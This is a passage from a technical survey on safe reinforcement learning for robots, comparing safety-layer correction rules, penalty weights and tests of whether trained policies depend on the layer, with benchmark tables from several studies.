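Markgraf and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table shows results for TD3 with the safety layer in the environment. Each cell gives the average return, with corrections per episode in brackets.

| Weight | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 (0.01) | −49.4 (194) | −34.2 (84) | −16.1 (17) |
| 0.1 | −13.2 (0.03) | −49.8 (170) | −34.2 (86) | −18.7 (3) |
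| 0.5 | −29.3 (0) | −43.8 (64) | −32.7 (80) | −20.0 (0.4) |
| 1 | −23.3 (0.07) | −43.3 (66) | −39.1 (94) | −23.1 (0) |
| 2 | −45.5 (0) | −42.8 (46) | −48.1 (97) | −20.9 (0) |

The penalty worked well on the quadrotor, where a weight of 2 removed three quarters of the corrections and raised the return. The quadrotor's target lies well inside the safe set, so avoiding corrections also helps with the task.

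On the pendulum, the policy trained without a penalty needed only one correction in about a hundred episodes, yet a penalty weight of 2 made the return four times worse. The penalty must have done its damage during training, when exploration noise produces unsafe proposals. Its scale may be part of the reason. The pendulum's action runs from −8 to 8, so if the penalty uses these units, a weight of 2 subtracts 2 points for a single correction of size 1, while a whole episode normally loses about 11.5.

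In the energy task, the penalty nearly eliminated corrections but lowered the return. The policy apparently learned to stay away from limits even when approaching them would have raised the return.

Navigation is the strangest case, because a higher penalty led to more corrections. An obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe actions lie at the edge of the safe set. A blurred critic explains why corrections persist there, but a larger penalty weight should still reduce them. In theory, the policy could propose the corrected actions itself and incur no penalty, so the training must have failed. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task in this environment.

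The next table compares the policy placement's return at the best of the four weights with the environment placement's best result with or without a penalty.

| Task | Policy, no penalty | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic | Environment, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | −11.5 |
| Quadrotor | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | −42.8 |
| Navigation | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | −32.7 |
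| Energy | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | −16.1 |

Both additions largely fixed the problems with the policy placement. The penalty critic did better in the three tasks where safety and the task mostly agree, and the per-sample loss did better in navigation, as the half-plane example suggests. Most of these gaps are smaller than the spread between runs. Choosing the best weight after seeing the returns also favours methods with several weights to choose from.

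The per-sample loss was much less sensitive to its weight on the pendulum, where the return stayed between −8.1 and −8.8. This loss has no direct effect on a proposed action that is already safe, so even a large weight can't push the policy away from the edge of the safe region. The penalty critic also worked with a weight of 2 on the pendulum. It doesn't affect what the task critic learns, whereas a reward penalty makes one network fit both the task reward and the penalty, and a large penalty may obscure the task reward.

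With A2C, the reward penalty and the penalty critic are equivalent. On the pendulum, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25 and cut corrections from 170 to 0.5 per episode, but at a weight of 2 the return fell back to −156. A per-sample loss on the mean of the policy's distribution gave a return between −7 and −8 at every weight. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better, with a return of −50 at its best weight, compared with −59 for the per-sample loss and −66 with neither. In navigation, every penalty made A2C worse. A weight of 2 lowered its return from −19 to −56 and raised corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. The published A2C figures for the energy task are unreliable because the per-sample-loss column repeats the TD3 numbers.

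Markgraf and colleagues recommend the environment placement without a penalty as a baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They reserve the policy placement, with one of its two additions, for tasks where a higher return is worth the extra computing time. The reward penalty adds almost no computing time, so an engineer can test several weights, starting with one that makes the penalty for a typical correction small compared with the reward for a step.

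## Testing whether the policy leans on the layer

A policy trained behind a safety layer can come to rely on it, proposing actions that would crash the drone if the layer didn't correct them. This reliance may be harmless, in which case training it away lowers the return without any benefit. It may also hide the fact that the policy has learned very little. Measuring the policy with the layer on, off and altered can distinguish these cases, but no single measurement is enough.

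### When reliance costs nothing

Suppose actions are safe if u₁ is at most 1, and the return is −(u₁ − 3)² − (u₂ − 1)². The return is highest at (3, 1), which is unsafe, and the best safe action is (1, 1), which earns −4. With projection, a policy that proposes (1.01, 1) and one that proposes (50, 1) both execute (1, 1). If the policy and the layer always run together, both policies earn the best safe return, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues implies.

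That holds only while the layer is accurate and unchanged, and while its corrections cause little harm or delay. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) points out that emergency braking can make people uncomfortable and strain the hardware, and that a robot needs time to recover from a full stop. Relying on constant overrides also gives the layer more chances to fail. If a learned filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, a policy that makes unsafe proposals on 30 percent of steps executes an unsafe action about every 3,300 steps, compared with every 100,000 steps for a policy that makes them on 1 percent.

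Proposals far outside the safe set magnify small errors in the layer. Turning the layer's estimate of the boundary by 5 degrees around (1, 1) changes the action for the proposal (50, 1) to (1.37, −3.25) and lowers the return from −4 to −20.7. The same error barely changes the action for the proposal (1.01, 1).

A policy can also leave the difficult part of the task to the fallback controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a possible example. Its policies normally choose both a control command and the time until the next one. When that time was fixed and the policy learned only the command, a pendulum run degenerated into a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller, and the safety layer intervened on 80.6 percent of steps.

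### What each rule invites

| Rule | Likely form of reliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Proposals far outside the safe set | Moving a proposal straight out from a flat boundary doesn't change the executed action |
| Safety filter | Frequent corrections, and a policy fitted to one filter's settings | The policy learns the filtered motion as if it were the drone's own |
| Fallback replacement | The fallback as a free controller | Any unsafe proposal hands over control |
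| Uniform replacement | Unsafe proposals that pay off | A random safe action can earn more than one at the edge |
| Repeated draws | A policy centred outside the safe set | This concentrates the executed actions near the edge |
| Remapping | Complete dependence on the map | The same output means a different action in each state |

With projection and no correction penalty, the exact gradient does not push an unsafe proposal back toward the safe set, so noise, critic errors or updates from other states can move it a long way. Even without this drift, corrections can be frequent, as they were in Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task.

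Under fallback replacement, a policy has the most incentive to rely on the layer when the fallback does the task well. For example, a controller that brakes to a standstill does much of what a hovering drone needs, but it slows a racing drone whenever it takes over.

### Five measurements

To test for reliance, an engineer freezes the policy's weights and runs the policy under each condition from the same set of safe starting states, repeating this for several training seeds. Exploration noise should match its setting in operation. The table shows the tests for three policies in the example above. In the last row, a fallback controller that always executes (−3, 1) replaces projection.

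| Measurement | Proposes (1, 1) | Proposes (1.01, 1) | Proposes (50, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean size of correction | 0 | 0.01 | 49 |
| Return, layer on | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Return, layer off | −4 | −3.96 | −2,209 |
| Violations, layer off | None | Every step | Every step |
| Return, different layer | −4 | −36 | −36 |

The intervention rate shows how often the drone depends on the layer, but it counts a correction of 0.01 the same as one of 49. It also depends on the filter's design, since a multi-step filter makes smaller but more frequent corrections. With repeated draws, the average number of draws per step is more informative than the intervention rate.

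The mean size of correction distinguishes the last two policies. An engineer should compute it over the corrected steps as well as over all steps, because large corrections barely affect the overall average if they are rare. With a fallback controller, the size depends mostly on which action the fallback chooses. In the braking example, where the drone must brake at 0.48 or more, projection changes a proposal of 0.47 by 0.01, but a fallback that brakes at 2 changes it by 1.53.

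The return with the layer on is the figure that matters if the layer will always be there, but it doesn't show whether the policy or the layer produced it. Running a random policy behind the same layer gives a baseline. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports this test in a maze with hidden traps. Random moves led to a crash after about 12 steps on average without a layer, and to the exit after about 47 steps with a layer that blocked unsafe moves. Reaching the exit in this maze is therefore little evidence that a trained policy has learned anything, unless it gets there faster than the random one.

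The layer-off test should take place in simulation and measure both return and violations. In the table, the second policy earns slightly more without the layer because the task rewards crossing the boundary, so a high return doesn't show that the policy is safe. A single mistake can also take the drone into states it never visited in training, so a low return doesn't show how many proposals were bad. Recording the time of the first violation helps to distinguish a single mistake from many bad proposals. If 200 independent episodes produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent per episode, at the 95 percent confidence level.

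The test should also count failures that the layer was not designed to prevent. *ShieldNN* (2020) tested driving policies in simulation, some trained with an obstacle-avoidance filter and some without. It ran 200 episodes for each group with the filter on and 200 with it off. Policies trained with the filter hit the curb more often than those trained without it, during and after training.

Testing under a different layer shows whether the policy has adapted to one correction rule. The second policy in the table does almost as well as the first until the rule changes, and then it loses 32 points for an overshoot of 0.01. The result applies only to the change the engineer tried, so it makes sense to test likely changes, such as a wider safety margin, a slower filter or the fallback that takes over when a solver fails.

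Turning the layer off is not a meaningful test of a remapped policy. In the braking example, the policy proposes −0.63 to brake at 1. Without the map, that output would accelerate the drone toward the wall, although the policy has made no mistake. Changing the safe set is a more informative test. If the engineer adds a margin of 5 centimetres, the safe actions run from about 0.98 to 2, and the same output brakes at 1.33. Under projection, a policy that proposes 1 would still brake at 1. The remapped policy stays safe, but its behaviour changes even where its old action is still allowed.

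### Early evidence of dependence

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test whether agents come to depend on a safety layer. They used 88 configurations with ten random seeds each, and tested every final policy for 100 episodes with the layer on and 100 with it off. In the main task, a spacecraft had to dock with another at low speed, and the layer enforced speed limits that became stricter as the two got closer.

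The table shows how often PPO with a fallback controller docked successfully. The layer either simulated the fallback's path or used a formula for the safe set to determine when to switch.

| Task | Safety check | Correction penalty | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Simulated path | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | Simulated path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D | Simulated path | No | 50% | 44% |
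| 3D | Simulated path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D | Formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D | Formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes learn to depend on the safety layer. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and it varied between random seeds within the same configuration. A penalty made it less likely but didn't rule it out.

The fifth row shows why success alone is a poor test. Without the layer, the policy docked almost as often, but it broke the speed limits about 155 times in an average episode of 230 steps, versus about once with the penalty.

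They found that agents trained with fallback controllers that had a formula for the safe set depended least on the safety layer, while agents trained with barrier filters succeeded earlier but had lower returns. They attribute this to the timing of the corrections, since a fallback that acts only at the last moment leaves the agent more freedom to explore. These results reduce the worry that an agent will rely on the fallback instead of learning the task. In their pendulum task, the fallback could do the agent's job by pushing the pendulum back upright, yet PPO learned to balance it without ever needing the fallback.

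PPO came to depend on the layer when the training data recorded the executed actions as if the policy had chosen them. On the pendulum, the layer then intervened about 28 times per 200-step episode. With the layer off, the average episode lasted only 65 steps before the pendulum fell too far.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar problem with a layer that blocked actions likely to lead to a violation soon. The layer improved performance during learning, but after it was removed, the final policies caused more violations than policies trained without it. The paper concludes that the layer must stay on during operation.

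### Three changes to training

*Safety Filtering While Training* tested how best to train a policy that will keep its filter. It made three changes to standard training, separately and in every combination:

1. A predictive filter corrects the actions during training.
2. The reward includes a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction.
3. Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. If it finds none, training draws another starting state.

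The simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly its figure eight, which extended slightly beyond its position limits. The policy controlled the thrust of four rotors 50 times per second. The researchers trained each version on five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

All three changes together gave the highest return, the fastest convergence and the fewest violations during training. Safe starting states alone also improved the return and sped up learning. Versions that combined them with filtered actions reached 80 percent of their final return in a tenth as many training steps as standard training. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long to compute, so most of that advantage would disappear where simulation is fast.

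The next table repeats the earlier results for the four penalty weights and adds standard training and the returns without the filter. The second row is a baseline trained with a penalty for constraint violations but no filter.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Steps with violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Standard, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
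| All changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policies trained without a filter earned less return when one was added, because they had never learned to fly with its corrections. The policy with a weight of 1 earned the most return with the filter but lost 85 percent of it when the filter was removed.

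A weight of 10 looks like the better choice if the filter might fail. It barely lowered the average return with the filter on. Turning the filter off left that average unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so the policy was much less dependable. All the policies violated constraints when they flew without the filter, though less often at higher weights, and none did in testing with it on. *Safety Filtering While Training* therefore advises keeping the filter, even for policies trained with a penalty.

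The researchers then trained policies in a simulation of the quadrotor and flew each one five times on the real drone with the filter on. Each flight allowed 15 seconds to complete the figure eight twice, and the maximum return was 375. Standard training gave a return of 263.5, and training with the three changes and a weight of 1 gave 316.1. However, a policy trained with only a violation penalty earned 311.7 and sent smoother commands, so most of the gain in return did not require a filter during training. The filter's clearer benefit was to reduce violations during training from 14.3 percent of steps to 6.3 percent.

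### Training for a life without the layer

Some robots can't easily run a filter. A humanoid has limited computing power on board, and noise in its estimate of its own position can mislead the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use a barrier filter in training and remove it afterwards. To teach the policy to do without it, they add a term to the reward:

r = min(∇h(s)·a + κh(s), 0) + exp(−‖a − φ(s, a)‖² / σ²) − 1

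The action here is a velocity. The first part measures how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition. The rest is a correction penalty that never exceeds 1, so it can't overwhelm the task reward. This penalty is nearly flat for corrections much larger than σ, so the first part has to guide the policy back. The slope of the first part doesn't shrink toward zero at the edge of the safe set, as a squared penalty's would.

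The filter uses the continuous-time barrier condition, although the simulation moves in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the resulting error in the safety bound shrinks to zero as the step length does. Their humanoid simulation used 5-millisecond steps.

They tested each part of the method in a task where a point had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

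| Training | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with a filter perform almost identically until the filter is switched off. The one trained without the reward term then does worse than a policy that never had any protection. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the policy's ability to succeed without the filter, since adding the filter to training raises success with the filter off by only 0.8 points. The filter mainly prevents collisions during training and speeds up learning. It contributed more when random disturbances affected the motion. In that case, policies trained with both succeeded 91.7 percent of the time with the filter off, compared with 87.6 percent for the reward term alone.

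On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These runs show that removing the filter can work on hardware, but they are demonstrations without failure rates. In the navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1 to 7.3 percent, which would be too high for a robot working beside people.

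Carr and colleagues removed their layer before the end of training so that the agent could still learn from its mistakes. They used six grid-world tasks with 5,000 training episodes and began the removal after 1,000. One version switched the layer off at once, while the other applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Violations after learning averaged 502 with sudden removal, 5 with gradual removal and 1,023 for agents that never had a layer. Gradual removal still caused 27 violations during learning, so it is unsuitable where even one crash is unacceptable. The tasks also had only a few discrete actions, and it is unclear how well the schedule would work for a drone.

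### Fewer emergency stops

Thumm and colleagues wanted to keep the layer but make it intervene less harshly. Their layer checks the robot's motion at every control step and stops the robot if the next step might leave no safe way to stop. A fixed penalty for these stops was hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, but with a penalty of 0.1 the agent put avoiding these stops ahead of its task and performed poorly.

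They added an earlier check instead. Each policy action lasts several control steps, so the layer first simulates the whole action followed by braking. If this motion could hit something, one version tries random actions until it finds a safe one, while the other looks for a safe target position near the intended one. The emergency stop remains as a last resort.

With a simulated six-joint arm working near a person, the original layer stopped the robot on 2.5 percent of the policy's steps. Random replacement and projection both reduced this to about 0.25 percent. Random replacement didn't lower the arm's performance, but projection lowered it slightly. In the navigation tasks, projection was more effective because random replacement often failed to find a safe action.

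This doesn't make the policy less dependent on the layer, since a gentler correction replaces the emergency stop. A test of these methods should therefore count early corrections and stops separately. If it counted only the stops, an improvement in the layer would look like an improvement in the policy.

### Training the policy to cooperate

Two projects from 2026 treat the filter as a permanent part of the robot. They train the policy on the task reward alone, with no correction penalty, and rely on the filter for safety.

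*Turning Safety into Competence* applies this to a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The S2C method first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with this filter and keeps the same filter in operation. The policy is meant to "cooperate with the filter" and choose tactics that avoid needless corrections.

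The paper extends the theorem of Oh and colleagues to two players. A pair of policies is in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. Otherwise, a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player would also gain by switching in the filtered game, contradicting the equilibrium there.

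The experiments compared S2C with four other training methods, each tested without a filter and with the S2C filter added only after training. The table shows results for S2C and two of these methods. Early termination ends a training episode at the first violation, and the Lagrangian method uses an adaptive penalty. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Method | Symmetric game, wins | Symmetric game, safe episodes | Attack and defence, wins | Attack and defence, safe episodes |
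|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made the robots safer in most cases, but it didn't make them play as well as S2C. In the second game, it cut the early-termination policy's wins by 22 points. According to the paper, this happens because these policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter constantly interrupts them. S2C was also the hardest to exploit in the symmetric game. Its strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods.

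The S2C robot played ten real matches against a person as attacker and ten as defender. It succeeded in 70 percent of the matches in each role, and was safe in 80 percent as attacker and 90 percent as defender. The other methods were tested without the filter, so the results don't separate the effect of training with the filter from the effect of having it during the match.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter and the policy together. The filter is a neural network that changes each proposed action only as much as needed to meet a condition set by a learned safety critic. If no action meets the condition, the filter moves the proposed action toward the one with the least predicted harm.

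Zhang and colleagues' clearest evidence for cooperation comes from leaving the filter out of the policy's training but keeping it in operation. In a simulated driving task, this lowered the return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes from 100 to 98.4 percent. In a simpler braking task, the return fell only from −220.6 to −230.5. They suggest that an unadapted policy also harms the filter, because it proposes many unsafe actions, which fill the training data. When they trained a new policy with an already trained filter, the policy earned a return of 18.46 in the driving task with no violations. So one filter can serve more than one policy, though this doesn't show that a policy can switch to another filter.

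The method also worked for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. The humanoid stayed safe in 99.95 percent of episodes and kept 97 percent of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in 80.4 percent. But adding a simple barrier filter to that unfiltered policy worked nearly as well, with 99.71 percent safe episodes and almost the same return. A policy benefits less from adapting to the filter when the filter rarely conflicts with the task.

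When a push knocked the humanoid off balance, FAITH stayed safe in 85.5 percent of episodes, the best barrier filter in 84.5 percent, and the unfiltered policy in 21.5 percent. FAITH had learned to fall away from the protected area, which lowered its return to 80, compared with 123 for the unfiltered policy.

The case for cooperation is strong if the same filter will always be present. Policies trained with the filter usually earn more reward than policies that have it added later, and the best result in the CBF-RL navigation test also came from keeping the filter on. But the theorems behind S2C and FAITH assume a perfect filter, and both projects use learned ones. Even with its filter running, S2C had a violation in about one episode in ten. A correction penalty might reduce the number of unsafe proposals that reach such a filter, as it did for the quadrotor, but neither project tested one.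 They also didn't test the finished policies with the filter off, so their experiments don't show how much protection would remain if it failed.

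## Comparing the rules on the same tasks and choosing one

In theory, several correction rules allow the same best return, so the choice between them depends on how well agents learn with each. Two benchmark studies from before 2025 compared several rules on identical tasks. One favoured random replacement and advised against projection, while the other found projection a good starting point.

### Two balancing tasks

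Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, uniform replacement and masking on a pendulum and the flat drone, which had to hover at a fixed point. Masking linearly remapped continuous actions and removed unsafe discrete actions from the list. All three rules used the same control-invariant set to define which states were safe.

Five algorithms trained the policies: TD3, SAC, PPO, a version of PPO with discrete actions, and DQN, a Q-learning algorithm. Each ran with ten random seeds. No policy with a safety layer violated the constraints. On the pendulum, nearly every combination ended with an average reward between −0.06 and −0.15, so the rules differed little on that task.

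The next table shows the trained policies' average reward on the drone without a correction penalty. Zero is the best reward. The last two columns give the intervention rates.

| Algorithm | Projection | Uniform replacement | Masking | Interventions, projection | Interventions, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.43 | 47% | 23% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 46% | 2% |
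| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 26% | 12% |
| DQN | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 12% | 0% |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 with an intervention rate of 5 percent, and projection scored −0.20 with a rate of 52 percent. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement scored −0.18 and projection −0.24. But projection did better than replacement with PPO, and masking did best with TD3. Standard deviations in the table's reward columns range from 0.01 to 0.16, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

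The gap in interventions is clearer. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting to the boundary often leaves a small safe set at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrink that set. A random safe action is more likely to take the drone back to where it has more room to maneuver.

### Which record to store

The same experiments tested the four kinds of training record. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from training curves averaged over the five algorithms that storing executed actions helps projection and hurts replacement. The final drone results show a different pattern when split by algorithm. In the table below, the PPO columns show the mean of its two versions, and the off-policy columns show the mean of TD3, SAC and DQN.

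| Record | Projection, PPO | Projection, off-policy | Replacement, PPO | Replacement, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Executed action | −0.44 | −0.15 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Both | −0.37 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.15 |

Storing only executed actions made PPO much worse under both rules, as expected for an on-policy method. It helped off-policy learners slightly with projection and made no difference with replacement, so the algorithm matters more than the correction rule when deciding what to store. A penalty was the best or nearly the best option in every column, and even a constant penalty helped.

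### Limits of the first benchmark

The continuous mask worked only with boxes that had the same centre as the full action range. In the braking example, the full range is −2 to 2, so its centre is 0. At 1.25 metres from the wall, the safe actions run from about −0.47 to 2, but the largest safe box centred on 0 stops at about 0.47, which excludes all firm braking. At 1.15 metres, 0 is unsafe, so no centred box fits. The benchmark's results for continuous masking are therefore weak evidence about gauge maps or ray masks.

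Both tasks also reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set, so the behaviour that earns reward also avoids corrections. This favours a penalty and does little harm to random replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. In their experience, small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection needed a backup. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites their ranking, in which replacement performed best.

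### Thirteen algorithms on four robots

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* covers 13 variants of TD3 and SAC, with ten seeds each. The constraints are fixed formulas that limit torque or power, so the layer always has the full set of allowed actions. The benchmark did not test random replacement.

The table gives average returns. "Projection" means that the critic learned from proposed actions and the learner paid a penalty for violations.

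| Robot and constraint | TD3, projection | TD3, Frank-Wolfe | TD3, alpha-projection | TD3, radial squashing | SAC, projection | SAC, alpha-projection | SAC, radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, squared torque | 19.70 | 19.70 | 18.46 | 18.76 | 19.45 | 18.97 | 15.69 |
| Reacher, angle-dependent torque | 18.53 | 17.97 | 18.34 | 17.79 | 18.49 | 14.94 | −2.26 |
| HalfCheetah, total power | 8,475 | 6,213 | 9,165 | 8,736 | 9,973 | 9,646 | 7,904 |
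| HalfCheetah, angle-weighted power | 10,003 | 7,166 | 9,898 | 9,515 | 10,318 | 10,235 | 8,369 |
| Hopper, power and torque | 3,261 | 1,785 | 3,260 | 3,251 | 2,992 | 2,867 | 3,300 |
| Walker2d, positive power | 4,898 | 4,454 | 4,071 | 4,341 | 4,595 | 4,268 | 4,319 |

Projection was never far behind the best method, and SAC with projection was among the strongest choices overall. Frank-Wolfe did well on Reacher but fell behind on most of the larger robots. These scores come from the best version of each policy saved during training, so they don't show any later collapse in performance.

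Differentiating through the projection was too slow for the usual batches of 100 or more recorded steps. With batches of 16 and a penalty, it scored 7,306 on HalfCheetah and 3,292 on Walker2d. The simpler projection method scored 6,787 and 3,767 under the same conditions, so the extra computation brought no consistent gain.

The benchmark measured computing time over the first 1,000 updates on HalfCheetah. With small batches, alpha-projection and radial squashing added 140 to 150 percent to the runtime of SAC with projection. They were still much faster than differentiating through a solver. Frank-Wolfe became considerably slower as the batches grew.

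### Comparisons since then

Improved masks are no longer restricted to centred boxes. In tests by Stolz and colleagues, these masks matched random replacement on quadrotors and clearly beat it on a navigation task and a walking robot. This supports the first benchmark's result for hovering, but not as a general ranking of the rules.

Hung and colleagues compared their own method, repeated draws with a penalty, with the projection methods from the robotics benchmark, which they reran using the benchmark's code and settings. Their method learned faster and earned consistently high returns. The gap was clear in network traffic and bike sharing, where they argue that projection cannot directly find the best solution. In the network task, none of the deterministic projection policy's proposed actions satisfied the constraints, compared with 4 percent of the SAC policy's and 94 percent of those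 from repeated draws.

Their method was also faster in use, taking 57 seconds to produce a million HalfCheetah actions, compared with 180 for Frank-Wolfe and 212 for the deterministic projection policy. Projection is therefore a weaker default for resource allocation than the robot results suggest.

*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds evidence against Frank-Wolfe on tasks with state constraints. In one three-dimensional task, Frank-Wolfe caused fewer violations than the paper's method but converged to a significantly lower return.

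*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) is the most informative recent test of projection. Cinun and Hu used SAC to train a four-legged robot to walk past obstacles, with a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop safely. The critic learned from executed actions. One version of the policy update used the exact Jacobian of the projection, and another replaced it with the identity matrix, which passes the critic's gradient to the proposed action unchanged.

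The table gives success rates on three sets of unfamiliar obstacles, from least to most different from the training maps. The filter was on in every test.

| Jacobian | Correction penalty | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Identity | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

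When a robot cuts a corner, its best safe action is often on the boundary, where the identity version, which leaves out the Jacobian, keeps pushing the proposal outward. This may explain why that version did so badly and why the penalty, which pushes the proposal back inward, helped it on every map. With the exact Jacobian, the penalty helped only on the most familiar maps.

This doesn't contradict Markgraf and colleagues, who often got better results by treating the layer as part of the environment, because Cinun and Hu did not test that option with their filter. Their result shows that if the critic learns from executed actions, the policy update needs the right Jacobian.

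### Why the rankings differ

The location of the best action explains much of the disagreement. The best action for a hovering drone is well inside the safe set, so a random correction does little harm. A running robot with a power limit can usually go faster by using all the power it is allowed, so its best action is often on the boundary. Projection moves unsafe proposals to the boundary, while a random action leaves most of the available power unused.

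The choice of rule also depends on the shape of the safe set. Fixed torque limits often define a set with an obvious centre, which suits alpha-projection and radial squashing. Projection causes more action aliasing where many limits meet, as in a network with shared links.

Changing the learning algorithm can reverse a result even when the task and rule stay the same. On Reacher, radial squashing worked with TD3 under both torque limits but failed with SAC. The benchmark doesn't explain why, but SAC's entropy target may be part of the reason. SAC implementations commonly set this target to −2 for two action components. The squared-torque limit confines actions to a disc of area 0.157, where even uniformly random actions have an entropy of only −1.85, so SAC would keep the executed actions almost uniformly random. The angle-dependent limit allows a larger area at most joint angles, so this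 explanation fits SAC's worse result under that limit less well.

Tuning explains the largest reversal. On HalfCheetah with the same power limit, Frank-Wolfe had a return of 6,513 in the 2021 experiments of Lin and colleagues and 6,213 in the 2023 benchmark. Differentiating through the projection had a return of 1,399 in the first study and more than 7,000 in the second. Lin and colleagues rarely updated that policy, and the benchmark used TD3 instead of the older DDPG. The benchmark also added TD3's refinements to Frank-Wolfe, but Frank-Wolfe's return hardly changed.

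### Six questions for choosing a rule

No single ranking covers these differences, but an engineer can narrow the choice by answering six questions about the task.

1. Can the layer compute the whole safe set at every step? If so, every rule is available. If it can only check individual actions, the options are a fallback controller and repeated draws. A barrier function or predictive model makes projection possible without a full description of the set.

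2. Is the set convex? Projection and remapping are safest to use when it is. A ray mask also works if the set has no gaps along any ray from its centre. For separate pieces, the engineer can use repeated draws, restrict the layer to one convex piece, or let the policy choose a piece explicitly.

3. Is the policy deterministic? If so, it needs a slope to learn from, which favours an invertible remapping or projection with a penalty. SAC belongs here as well, because its update differentiates through the sampled action. PPO doesn't need this slope, so random and fallback replacement suit it better. PPO should always store proposed actions.

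4. Does the best action usually lie on the boundary? If it does, projection or a gauge map is a better choice than random replacement, and any penalty should start small. If the best action lies well inside, a penalty is likely to help, and random or fallback replacement becomes attractive.

5. Will the layer stay on in use? If it will, train with the same rule and settings, since adding a filter afterwards often costs return. If the layer may be absent, avoid remapping, add a penalty and test the policy without the layer.

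6. How much time does each step allow? The slowest correction has to fit, including any repeated draws or failed attempts by a solver. If it doesn't, the engineer needs a closed-form rule or a fallback that is ready when time runs out. Training needs a separate time budget, because it may involve hundreds of simulated robots.

If the answers conflict, the questions about computability and time take priority, because a rule that the layer cannot finish computing is useless, however well an agent would learn with it.

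### A drone holding position

For the flat drone with six state variables, an engineer can compute a convex safe set in advance. The best action is usually well inside it, so boundary behaviour matters little. If the layer stays on, a reasonable first choice is SAC or PPO with uniform replacement and a small penalty. With SAC, this combination scored −0.15 on this task and needed corrections on only 5 percent of steps, even though SAC needs a slope, which is in principle a reason to avoid replacement.

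A ray mask is worth trying with TD3, since even the restricted mask tested by Krasowski and colleagues beat replacement and projection with that algorithm. But if the drone may later fly without its safety layer, the mask is unsuitable, and projection with a penalty is the safer choice for a deterministic policy.

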